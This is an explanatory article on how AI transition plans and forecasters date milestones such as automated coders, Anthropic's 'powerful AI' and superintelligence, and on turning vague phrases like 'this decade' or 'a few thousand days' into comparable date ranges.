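# Comparing arrival dates in AI transition plans that define AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence differently

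## The milestones plans date and the kinds of date they give

An AI transition plan is a published account of how a company, a government or society at large might get through the arrival of AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. AI developers, forecasting groups, policy institutes and governments have all published such plans. The plans usually include dates, because a safeguard that takes four years to build is of little use if the danger is two years away.

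As of late 2026, four prominent plans and forecasts give dates within about four years of each other, but each date is for a different milestone. Three of the dates are predictions, and OpenAI's is a goal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, as the blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026).

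Summaries can easily obscure these differences. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the near future of AI, begins by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) within five years. But the news report it links to for Anthropic is about AI that could surpass human intelligence by 2027, and Anthropic itself uses the term "powerful AI" rather than "AGI".

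### What each milestone demands

A milestone is a level of AI capability, or of AI's effect on the world, that a plan expects to be reached by or around a given date. The table lists the main milestones roughly from least to most demanding. AGI is listed last because its place in that order varies with the definition.

| Milestone | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
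| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Powerful AI | AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and works autonomously on long tasks |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
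| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| AGI | No agreed threshold |

Most of these terms come from the AI Futures Project, whose members also wrote *AI 2027*. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of how AI might automate its own development, gives the exact tests. The Automated Coder (AC) milestone has arrived if a present-day AI company could remove all its human coders, give the AI coders 5% of its computing power, and still code as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) frames the test as a choice between laying off the engineers and giving up the AI, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) kept that wording in August. Human engineers might still be useful to a company with an AC, but it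 would rather lose them than the AI.

The superhuman coder (SC), the first milestone in *AI 2027*, is older than AC and harder to reach. It has to match a company with 30 times as many coders, all as good as the original company's best and working 30 times as fast. That amounts to 900 times the original staff's coding hours. The project later made AC its headline milestone, with a weaker efficiency requirement. The difference between the date the team gave for SC in 2025 and the one it gave for AC in 2026 therefore reflects both the change of milestone and a change in the team's views.

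Besides coding well, a SAR needs what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the 2025 version of the test, the AI must qualify as an AC and, while using 1% of the company's computing power, show as much taste as the company's researchers would if they were all as skilled as the best one. This definition has also changed since the forecasts that accompanied *AI 2027*, in which a SAR had to match a research staff that was uniformly excellent, 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. The newer definition drops the two multipliers, so a SAR should arrive sooner, even if nothing else in the forecast has changed.

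TED-AI covers cognitive work in general rather than AI research alone. A system qualifies if, placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the jobs in the United States that people can do remotely. Of the project's terms, TED-AI is the closest to a working definition of AGI.

For superintelligence the project measures distance. It asks how far the best human stands above the median professional, and requires the AI to stand twice that distance above the best human. The unit is the standard deviation. One imagines an endless supply of people from the same population, finds the percentile at which the AI would fall among them, and converts that percentile into a position on a bell curve. If *s* is that position, the requirement is:

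s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)]

An ASI is three times as far above the median professional as the best human is. If the best human were 4 standard deviations above the median, an ASI would be 12 above it, far beyond anyone who has ever lived. The "median professional" is a hypothetical benchmark, the median result if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job.

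These definitions are precise, but some of the forecasts for them are better supported than others. The model tracks AI's ability to do AI research, and its write-up describes the step from there to general ability as very rough. The dates for TED-AI and ASI depend on that step, unlike those for AC and SAR.

### Where the order is unclear

Powerful AI is between SAR and TED-AI in the table. Its place below TED-AI is reasonably secure, because "most disciplines" is a lower bar than "virtually all cognitive tasks". Its place relative to SAR is less certain, because Anthropic describes powerful AI by its breadth and autonomy, while the SAR test concerns one company's choice of staff in one field. An AI could pass the SAR test and be mediocre at chemistry or law, in which case it would not be powerful AI. In principle, a system could also outdo prize-winning biologists and economists but choose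 machine-learning experiments less well than the best people at an AI company, or be too expensive for any company to use for that work.

Mowshowitz thinks the order matters little in practice, because a company with a SAR could use it to build better AI and would quickly reach TED-AI or superintelligence. This prediction about the speed of progress may be right, but people who reject it need to treat the milestones separately.

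Other milestones depend on AI's effect on the economy. In a 2020 report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. A simpler method is to extrapolate AI companies' revenue until it rivals world economic output. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025. It assumed that revenue would start at about $20 billion a year and grow about 4.1 times a year, which put it at $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The project acknowledged that it is unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI. Revenue depends on customers, regulators and chip supply as well as capability, so a milestone of this type could come well after TED-AI, or could partly precede it if weaker systems sold well enough.

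The clearest example of how much wording matters is a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites. The median answer was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Either milestone could be called AGI in ordinary conversation, but the median dates are 69 years apart. The project's response has been to "basically abandon the term" and to use AGI only as a loose name for the full set of milestones.

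"Superintelligence" has the same problem. Mowshowitz says it typically means AI that can do approximately everything better than you can, but in the same post he applies it to a system that can fully automate AI research, which is a SAR. On the AI Futures Project's scale, a SAR is three steps below superintelligence, with a "Superintelligent AI Researcher" and TED-AI in between.

The US government uses the word much more broadly. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes keep the old term, and nobody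 has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. A spam filter plausibly meets it, so superintelligence in this sense arrived decades ago.

Some officials have adopted the new term. On 13 November a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here." *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the exchange as almost a joke. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing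 "AI" in early December. A federal document from this period that sets a date for something involving "SI" may therefore concern software that has been running for years.

### Forecasts, targets, deadlines and scenario dates

Even when two authors mean the same milestone, they may be giving different kinds of date.

- A forecast is what someone expects, as when Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027.
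- A target is what an organisation aims for, such as OpenAI's March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.
- A deadline is when a measure must be in place. By Dickey's account, Trump's order gave his science and technology adviser 60 days, or until 28 November 2026, to propose legislative language on a federal definition of "super intelligence".
- A scenario date is when an event happens in a story. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company named OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world in late 2025.

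Only a forecast is a direct estimate of when something will arrive. A company can influence whether it meets its own target, and it may have reasons to choose an ambitious one, such as attracting staff or investors. A deadline can be entirely unrelated to AI capability. For example, the 60 days in Trump's order would have been the same whether superintelligence was one year away or fifty.

Scenario dates are the easiest to misread, because a story needs a definite year even when its writers are unsure. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would come, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 and Eli Lifland's 2030.

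### Median, mode and percentile

The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely. Percentiles generalise the median. The 10th percentile is the date by which arrival is 10% likely, and the 90th is the date by which it is 90% likely. Suppose a forecaster holds the following views about a milestone (the numbers are invented).

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
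|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 22% | 32% |
| 2029 | 14% | 46% |
| 2030 | 12% | 58% |
| 2031 | 9% | 67% |
| 2032 | 7% | 74% |
| 2033 | 6% | 80% |
| 2034 | 5% | 85% |
| 2035 | 5% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The mode is 2028, with a 22% chance. The median is 2030, because the cumulative chance is 46% at the end of 2029 and passes 50% about four months later. The 10th percentile falls at the end of 2027 and the 90th at the end of 2035. Although 2028 is the most likely year, there is a 68% chance that the milestone will not have been reached by the end of it. One newspaper could therefore accurately report that this forecaster expects the milestone in 2028, using the mode, and another could report 2030, using the median.

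The mode usually comes before the median and the average in these forecasts because the distribution is lopsided. A milestone can't arrive earlier than now, but there is no limit to how late it can arrive. Real forecasts can be far more lopsided than the invented one. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Lifland put the 10th percentile for full coding automation at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th. An average date would be of very little use here, and no average exists if a forecaster gives any weight to "never".

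In the 2023 survey, the academics' answers also depended heavily on whether the question asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year or the year by which that probability would reach a given level, though in principle both forms should yield the same distribution. Medians from different surveys are therefore strictly comparable only if the surveys asked the question in the same way.

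### Other reasons why two dates differ

One author may give the date when a system first exists inside a laboratory, and another the date when it is in wide use. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until some AI has a given capability, the time until it has some impact in the physical world, and the time until AI has actually taken over AI research, which no longer involves humans. The last distinction matters for SAR because the test is whether a company *would* rather rely on the AI, so a company could have a SAR and still keep its researchers.

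The definition of TED-AI allows for a delay between existence and wide use. The system must be able to do each of the remote jobs in question, but it only needs to be able to do any 10% of them at once, using half of the AI-relevant computing power in the United States. If the need for computing power grows in proportion to the work, doing all of the jobs at once could take up to five times what the whole country has. By this test, TED-AI could arrive years before it replaced most office workers, or before anyone outside the company had used it.

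Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for such a slowdown. An unconditional forecast has to allow for the chance that they or others succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a milestone arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule that out. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. The same forecaster's median date therefore falls before the end of 2027 if it assumes no slowdown, and after it otherwise.

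A model's output can also differ from its maker's own estimate. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project's model gave a median of late 2030 for coding automation. He moved his own estimate later, to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. A summary could give either date as "the AI Futures Project's forecast".

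Finally, forecasts go out of date quickly. The team's earlier model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman coder, and its replacement gave 2032 in December 2025. By April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues were moving their dates earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 the team expected a SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027. Within a year, the same people had changed their dates by more than the gap between many rival forecasters. Anthropic's date for powerful AI appears to match the SAR forecast, but Anthropic gave it 20 months earlier, in March 2025.

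## How to read a date out of a deadline or a phrase like "this decade"

Some of the best-known statements about when superintelligence will arrive don't give a year. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it "could arrive this decade" and gave itself four years to prepare. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that it was possible "in a few thousand days". Anyone comparing plans has to turn such phrases into dates, and two people using different rules will get different comparisons, even if they agree about everything in the plans.

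### A procedure in four steps

1. Record the exact words, the milestone, the speaker and the day. "Within ten years" has no end date until it has a start date. The milestone can also take some work. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, give the example of a computer scientist's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040. To use it, one has to read his paper closely enough to learn what would count as an Omega point and what wouldn't.
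2. Classify the date as a forecast, a target, a deadline or a scenario date. One document may contain several kinds, and each needs its own entry.
3. Write down what the words rule in and what they rule out. Someone who says that AI will not be here by 2080 thinks arrival before then is unlikely, but has given no clue about whether to expect it in 2090 or never.
4. Only then assign a range, and note what it is a range for: a median, an early percentile, or just a date the speaker called possible. If the words support no range, the entry is "no date".

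The number comes last because a coder who starts with one tends to find support for it in the wording. Armstrong and Sotala similarly warn that the aim is to extract a prediction that events could prove wrong, not to strengthen a claim the coder likes or weaken one the coder dislikes.

Even a plain year needs a convention for converting it to a date. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project compiled a history of his own and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts, he often had only a year, so he treated "2030" as a median of 2030.5, halfway through the year. This can be wrong by up to six months in either direction, which matters little for a forecast made in 2018 but more for one made in late 2026 about 2027.

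### Two earlier attempts to code predictions

Armstrong and Sotala faced this problem on a larger scale. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when AI with roughly human abilities would arrive. Some authors had given ranges and others medians, and a few had written about superintelligence or about AI slightly below the human level. Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year by the following rules:

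- For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
- If the author had named a year with a 50% chance of arrival, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's prediction.
- If the author had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. There were few such cases, and about as many of one kind as of the other.
- For phrases like "within thirty years" or "during this century", he read extracts from the source and judged whether the author meant a range or an end date.

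The last rule matters most for phrases like OpenAI's. Armstrong would have recorded "this decade" as 2026 if he had treated it as a range from 2023 to 2029, or as 2029 if he had treated it as an end date. OpenAI did not give either year as its median. The rule about weaker and stronger AI is also safer for his 95 predictions, where errors may roughly cancel out, than for a comparison of five plans, where entering one superintelligence date as an AGI date could change the result.

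The years from this exercise commonly had gaps of fifty years between them. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which included 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable, but that conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible values. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

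The mistake did not affect the predicted years, and some of the clustering remained when Armstrong regrouped an edited version of the data by profession. Of the predictions from researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people outside AGI, AI and futurism, though the groups were small.

AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies AI forecasts, edited the same collection and recoded it as the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The editors took out duplicates, summaries of surveys, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. They also added some predictions that the original had missed. This left 65. They then recorded up to two years for each statement, in place of Armstrong's one:

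- the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to have arrived
- the latest year by which it implies that AI is less likely than not to have arrived

A prediction can give a year by which AI is "more likely than not" to have arrived, a year by which it is "less likely than not" to have arrived, or both. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second, 2080. The median was 2037 for the "more likely than not" years and 2033 for the "less likely than not" years. Armstrong's method gave a median of 2030 for the same edited data. Much of the disagreement may come from his midpoint rule. AI Impacts points out that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean similar things, but his method could put their predictions 50 years apart.

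Recording two years has its own weakness, because the year in a statement may come from the question rather than the speaker's beliefs. Suppose someone who thinks AI will probably arrive by 2020 is asked whether it will exist in 2060. They answer yes, and the dataset records 2060. In an extreme case, "AI will obviously exist before 3000AD" is recorded as 3000. The "more likely than not" years are therefore upper limits on people's real medians.

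Both datasets also depend on who chose to speak. AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people and found that about half of the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, while the rest gave about the same dates. People with surprising views may be more inclined to publish them. Dates also differed by profession. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. These differences are a good reason to record who made a prediction along with its wording.

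The AI Impacts approach is the better model for the phrases in AI transition plans because it allows a statement to set only an upper or only a lower limit on the date. Applied strictly, it gives no year for "could arrive this decade", because OpenAI did not imply whether arrival by 2029 was more or less likely than not.

### What people mean by "can", "could" and "will"

"Could" is hard to convert into a percentage, even though official bodies publish conversion tables for some words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. But its list leaves out "can" and "could", although its reports use them repeatedly, as the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen notes in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022).

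Experiments suggest that speakers often use these words to describe an extreme possible outcome. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to complete sentences about the battery. Participants typically wrote that it *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5 hours, the maximum and a rare result. Yet when asked what such sentences conveyed, people took the "can" sentences to describe probable outcomes too. A speaker who says that something unlikely "can" happen may therefore lead the audience to expect it.

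The same person may call an outcome "possible" when it is unlikely and later judge it to be much more likely. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier study in which participants saw a chart of sea-level rise and picked 45 cm as a "possible" rise, though the chart gave it a frequency of 10%. When asked later how likely that rise was, they put it at 50%.

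"Possible" can also describe chances far below 10%. In the lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen describes a class exercise about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. 80% of the students wrote that it was "possible" to win $1,000. When he asked them what it was "almost impossible" to win, they wrote $1,000 again.

It isn't obvious whether a date described as possible is the early or the late end of what the speaker expects. Løhre and Teigen (2014), in *How Fast Can You (possibly) Do It*, ran three experiments on estimates of how long work would take. Statements about what a person can possibly do suggested short times, because they bring speed to mind, while statements about how long a task will possibly take suggested long ones. "Superintelligence could arrive this decade" is more like a statement about speed, so it plausibly refers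 to the early end. But this extrapolates from office tasks to a technology nobody has built, and it supports only a guess about direction, which can't be turned into a percentage.

Other evidence suggests that the effect has limits. When Juanchich and colleagues let people choose both the probability word and the outcome, only 15% of the statements were about extreme outcomes, and most were about the most common one. People seem to prefer extremes only with particular words, such as "possible". They still overestimated how likely their chosen outcome was. *Textual health warning labels on snus (Swedish moist snuff)* reports mixed results on whether "can" weakens a health warning. Readers of labels with "will" rated the ten-year risk higher than readers of labels with "can" did, but the difference for one-year risk was not statistically significant.

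"Likely" can also mislead, though it looks safer. Teigen reports that when people saw a range of projected costs for a highway, 79% of them called a narrow band in the middle "likely", though it had only a 16% chance. Few called the upper or lower tail likely, though each also had a 16% chance. People seem to use the word for typical outcomes, whatever their probability. So a forecaster who says AGI will likely arrive in 2030 may be giving the mode rather than the median.

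### OpenAI's "this decade"

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, meaning how to make them do what people intend. In the announcement, OpenAI forecast that superintelligence "could arrive this decade" and set a target of solving the core technical problems of aligning it within four years. The target also works as a deadline because it is for a safeguard.

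The milestone is clear enough. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, described it later that month to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) as a system vastly smarter than humans that could work much faster than they do and collaborate with many copies of itself. That is close to the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, though Leike gave no test for it. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it wrote about superintelligence instead of AGI to stress a much higher level of capability. OpenAI was very uncertain how fast AI would develop, so it had chosen to aim for the harder problem. The choice of milestone was therefore partly a precaution and does not imply that OpenAI thought AGI was already close.

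"This decade" has at least three possible end dates:

- the end of 2029, if the decade is the 2020s
- the end of 2030, if decades run from years ending in 1, as strict counting requires
- July 2033, if OpenAI meant ten years from the announcement

The most natural reading of "this decade" is the end of 2029. Someone who means ten years from now usually says "within a decade", and the news site SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms research team to tackle dangers of AI ‘superintelligence’* (2023) paraphrased the phrase as "by the end of the decade". Still, the earliest and latest readings are three and a half years apart, nearly as much as the spread between the four headline dates that opened the previous section.

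Even if we read the deadline as the end of 2029, we can't infer a median from the sentence, because it only says "could". Researchers who saw a 10% chance of superintelligence by then could have signed it, with medians well after 2029, and so could researchers who saw a 60% chance, whose medians would be before the end of 2029. The wording excludes few people other than those who thought the chance was negligible.

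On the day of the announcement, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI credited as a contributor, posted that there was "a good chance" of superintelligence this decade (the newsletter AI Authority reproduced his post). "A good chance" is stronger than "could", but it might mean 30% or 70%, and he was speaking for himself. His statement needs a separate entry, because attributing it to OpenAI would overstate what the company had published. OpenAI's entry is some chance of superintelligence by the end of 2029 (July 2033 at the latest reading), with no median date.

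### What the four-year deadline implies

The deadline is more informative. Four years from July 2023 is July 2027, and Leike gave the date as mid-2027. He told Filan that the team wanted a goal that was ambitious and felt achievable, and a result it could still use "even if AI progress actually happens really fast". If models were still too weak to help with the research after four years, he said, the problem would be less urgent and the team would have more time. The deadline therefore doesn't show that OpenAI expected superintelligence in 2027.

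A team that sets out to finish a safeguard by July 2027 is guarding against early arrival, much as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire that year. The deadline is therefore evidence about an early percentile. To estimate the median from it, one has to assume how large a chance of earlier arrival the team was willing to accept and how spread out its expectations were, because Leike gave neither number.

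Suppose the team accepted a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive before July 2027, and that the waiting time is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This shape is reasonable because a wait can't be negative but can be very long. Sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, measures the spread. With a sigma of 0.5, the wait has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.65 of the median. With a sigma of 1, the factor is 2.7.

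The 10th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations below its middle, so:

median wait = 4 years × e^(1.28 × sigma)

A sigma of 0.5 gives 7.6 years, which puts the median in early 2031. A sigma of 1 gives 14.4 years, which puts it in late 2037. The table also shows results for a more cautious team and a less cautious one.

| Accepted chance of arrival before July 2027 | Median if sigma is 0.5 | Median if sigma is 1 |
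|---|---|---|
| 5% | mid-2032 | early 2044 |
| 10% | early 2031 | late 2037 |
| 25% | early 2029 | mid-2031 |

The same deadline is thus compatible with medians 15 years apart. Forecasts from people who follow AI closely can be even wider than a sigma of 1 implies. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for full coding automation, for example, had its 90th percentile in 2085. A lognormal curve would need a sigma of about 1.1 to match the lower half of that forecast and about 1.7 to match the upper half. Superintelligence is a harder milestone than coding automation, so there is little reason to expect a narrower spread for it.

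The same announcement's forecast that superintelligence "could arrive this decade" is a partial check on these assumptions. With a 10% chance of arrival by July 2027, the chance by the end of 2029 would be 38% if sigma is 0.5 and 21% if it is 1. Someone with either number could reasonably make that forecast, so it is consistent with both values of sigma and doesn't help to choose between them.

A more serious problem is that the team did not choose four years on the basis of risk alone. Leike also called it a period that the team could realistically plan for and one short enough to create urgency. If four years was the fastest the team thought it could work, it may have accepted a much larger chance of being late than 10%, and the median would be earlier than the middle row of the table. If the team picked a short period mainly to motivate people, the accepted chance could be well below 5%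 and the median later than any in the table. The calculation has to assume how much risk the team accepted.

In the same interview, Leike said that to meet the goal, the team would want to be mostly done with its automated alignment researcher, a roughly human-level AI that does alignment research, in about three years, which would be mid-2026. He added the condition "assuming the capabilities are there", so the date is an internal project milestone, not a forecast of when AI would reach that level. As a forecast, its entry is "no date". OpenAI's later target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher needs a separate entry.

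Some deadlines, such as the 60 days in President Trump's order on "super intelligence", don't constrain any part of an arrival forecast, not even an early percentile. The length of a ban may reflect what its drafters think governments would accept, rather than a view on when the danger would arrive. A deadline is evidence about arrival only if the people who set it were trying to be ready in time, and the coder should be able to point to words that show this, as Leike's do.

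### Altman's "a few thousand days"

*The Intelligence Age*, which Altman published on his blog on 23 September 2024, drew attention for the sentence "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer but that he was confident of getting there.

Journalists read Altman's "a few thousand days" in several ways. In the *Fortune* article *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, Morris (2024) used a range of 2,000 to 5,000 days, or five and a half to almost 14 years. VentureBeat pointed out that a thousand days is roughly 2.7 years and called this much sooner than the five years that most experts give. A thousand days would have ended in June 2027, but Altman wrote "a few thousand". OODA Loop read the phrase as "within the next decade", or by September 2034.

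The range in *Fortune* is the most defensible. "A few thousand" excludes one thousand, and few people would use it for as many as ten thousand. 2,000 days after 23 September 2024 is in March 2030, and 5,000 days after is in June 2038. Some people would call 2,000 "a couple of thousand" and start "a few" at 3,000, which would move the start of the range to December 2032.

Altman said only that arrival is possible by the dates in the range March 2030 to June 2038. The range is not a confidence interval, because he allowed for a longer wait and so set no upper limit. His confidence in eventual arrival means he gave little weight to "never", but it has no date attached.

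Altman's use of "possible" may suggest that his median was no earlier than the range, because someone who thought arrival by then was probable would have said so. The research on "possible" gives this some support. But people also use weak words out of tact or caution. Teigen describes doctors who tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. The head of a company trying to build superintelligence has reasons to hedge in public, and also reasons to sound optimistic. Altman's entry therefore lists arrival as possible by some date between March 2030 and June 2038 and gives no median date.

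Some coverage dropped the hedge. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) reported him as "stating that the world will have superintelligence" in a few thousand days, though it added that he thought it might take a little longer. A coder who worked from that article would have recorded the milestone, the speaker and the number of days correctly, but would have recorded a prediction where Altman had mentioned a possibility.

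### The objection that this precision is false

A critic could object that this arithmetic makes vague remarks look like measurements. Altman did not have June 2038 in mind, and he could have named a month if he had wanted to. Research in psychology supports this objection. Teigen reports that David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten proposed that the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of what it describes, so a communicator who gives an exact figure for something nobody can calculate deserves less trust.

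The objection is right about single dates. The midpoint of Altman's range is April 2034. Under Armstrong's rules, 2034 would have been recorded as Altman's median, although nobody had predicted it. In a table, it would look just like the median of a forecaster who had built a model and published percentiles. An extracted entry should therefore give both ends of its range, never just the midpoint.

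Ranges are much less vulnerable. The months in "March 2030 to June 2038" come from the calendar, and the eight years between them show how little Altman committed himself to. Without the arithmetic, his wording would be just as vague, but readers would each choose their own dates, as the journalists did. When a result also depends on assumptions, as in the deadline calculation, the entry should state those assumptions and leave out months. The most precise entry the Superalignment deadline can support is roughly "median between 2031 and 2037 if the team accepted a 10% chance of being late".

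Entries marked "no date" should stay in the comparison. A missing date does not mean that the speaker expects a long wait. Dropping these entries would leave only the people who volunteered a date, and AI Impacts found signs that people who do so in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. If six out of ten plans give no usable median, a claim that "the plans" expect AGI by 2030 describes only the other four.

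## Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic's forecast gives a season and comes with a definition, which makes it look easier to use than "this decade" or "a few thousand days". But the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have published two versions of the definition and several wordings of the date. Depending on which definition and wording are used, the forecast can mean that Anthropic expected something close to TED-AI by early 2027, or that it thought something less demanding might arrive by then.

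### The definition, and which parts are testable

In March 2025 Anthropic listed four properties of powerful AI in a web post about its advice to the White House on AI policy. Amodei had given a longer list in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and he repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

| Property | Short version (March 2025) | Long version (October 2024, January 2026) |
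|---|---|---|
| Intellect | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields |
| Interfaces | Can use whatever a person doing digital work can use, including mouse, keyboard and browser | The same, and does all such tasks with more skill than the most capable humans in the world |
| Autonomy | Works through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed | Much the same |
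| Physical world | Controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | The same, and could in theory design its own equipment |
| Speed and number | Not listed | Millions of copies, working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Cooperation | Not listed | Copies work separately or together, as people would |

The short version sets no level of skill for the interface and physical control criteria, so a demonstration is enough to meet each one. A model that clumsily operates one laboratory robot arguably meets the physical control criterion.

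METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures autonomy by rating software tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. But the researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025) that Amodei's definition is ambiguous about whose time counts. Amodei could mean tasks that would take a person weeks, or he could mean that the AI itself works alone for weeks. An AI working at ten times human speed would finish a 40-hour task in four hours, so it could handle tasks that take a person weeks without being able to work alone for that long.

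Anthropic can calculate speed and number because it knows how many chips it has and how fast its models run on them. Outsiders would have to estimate both.

Intellect is the hardest property to test. There is no exam for Nobel-level ability, and three of the four disciplines that Anthropic named (computer science, mathematics and engineering) have no Nobel Prize. Testing for "most disciplines" also requires an agreed list of disciplines. Examples in Amodei's long version include proving unsolved theorems, which mathematicians can check, writing extremely good novels, which critics will disagree about, and writing difficult codebases from scratch.

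### What the verb does to the probability

In the web post, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and credited this to Amodei's 2024 essay. But Amodei's claim, which Greenblatt quotes, was weaker. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reported the essay in the same terms.

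The web post also summarises a formal submission to the White House, dated 6 March 2025, in which Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and referred readers to the essay for a fuller discussion. The summary is stronger than the submission because it uses "expect" instead of "could" and ends its range at early 2027, while the submission's range includes all of 2027.

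"As soon as" gives the earliest date a forecaster thinks possible, while "we expect" gives a central estimate. Greenblatt reads "we expect" as a probability above 50% and "could" as perhaps 25% or more. In his analysis, he assumed Anthropic meant about 50%.

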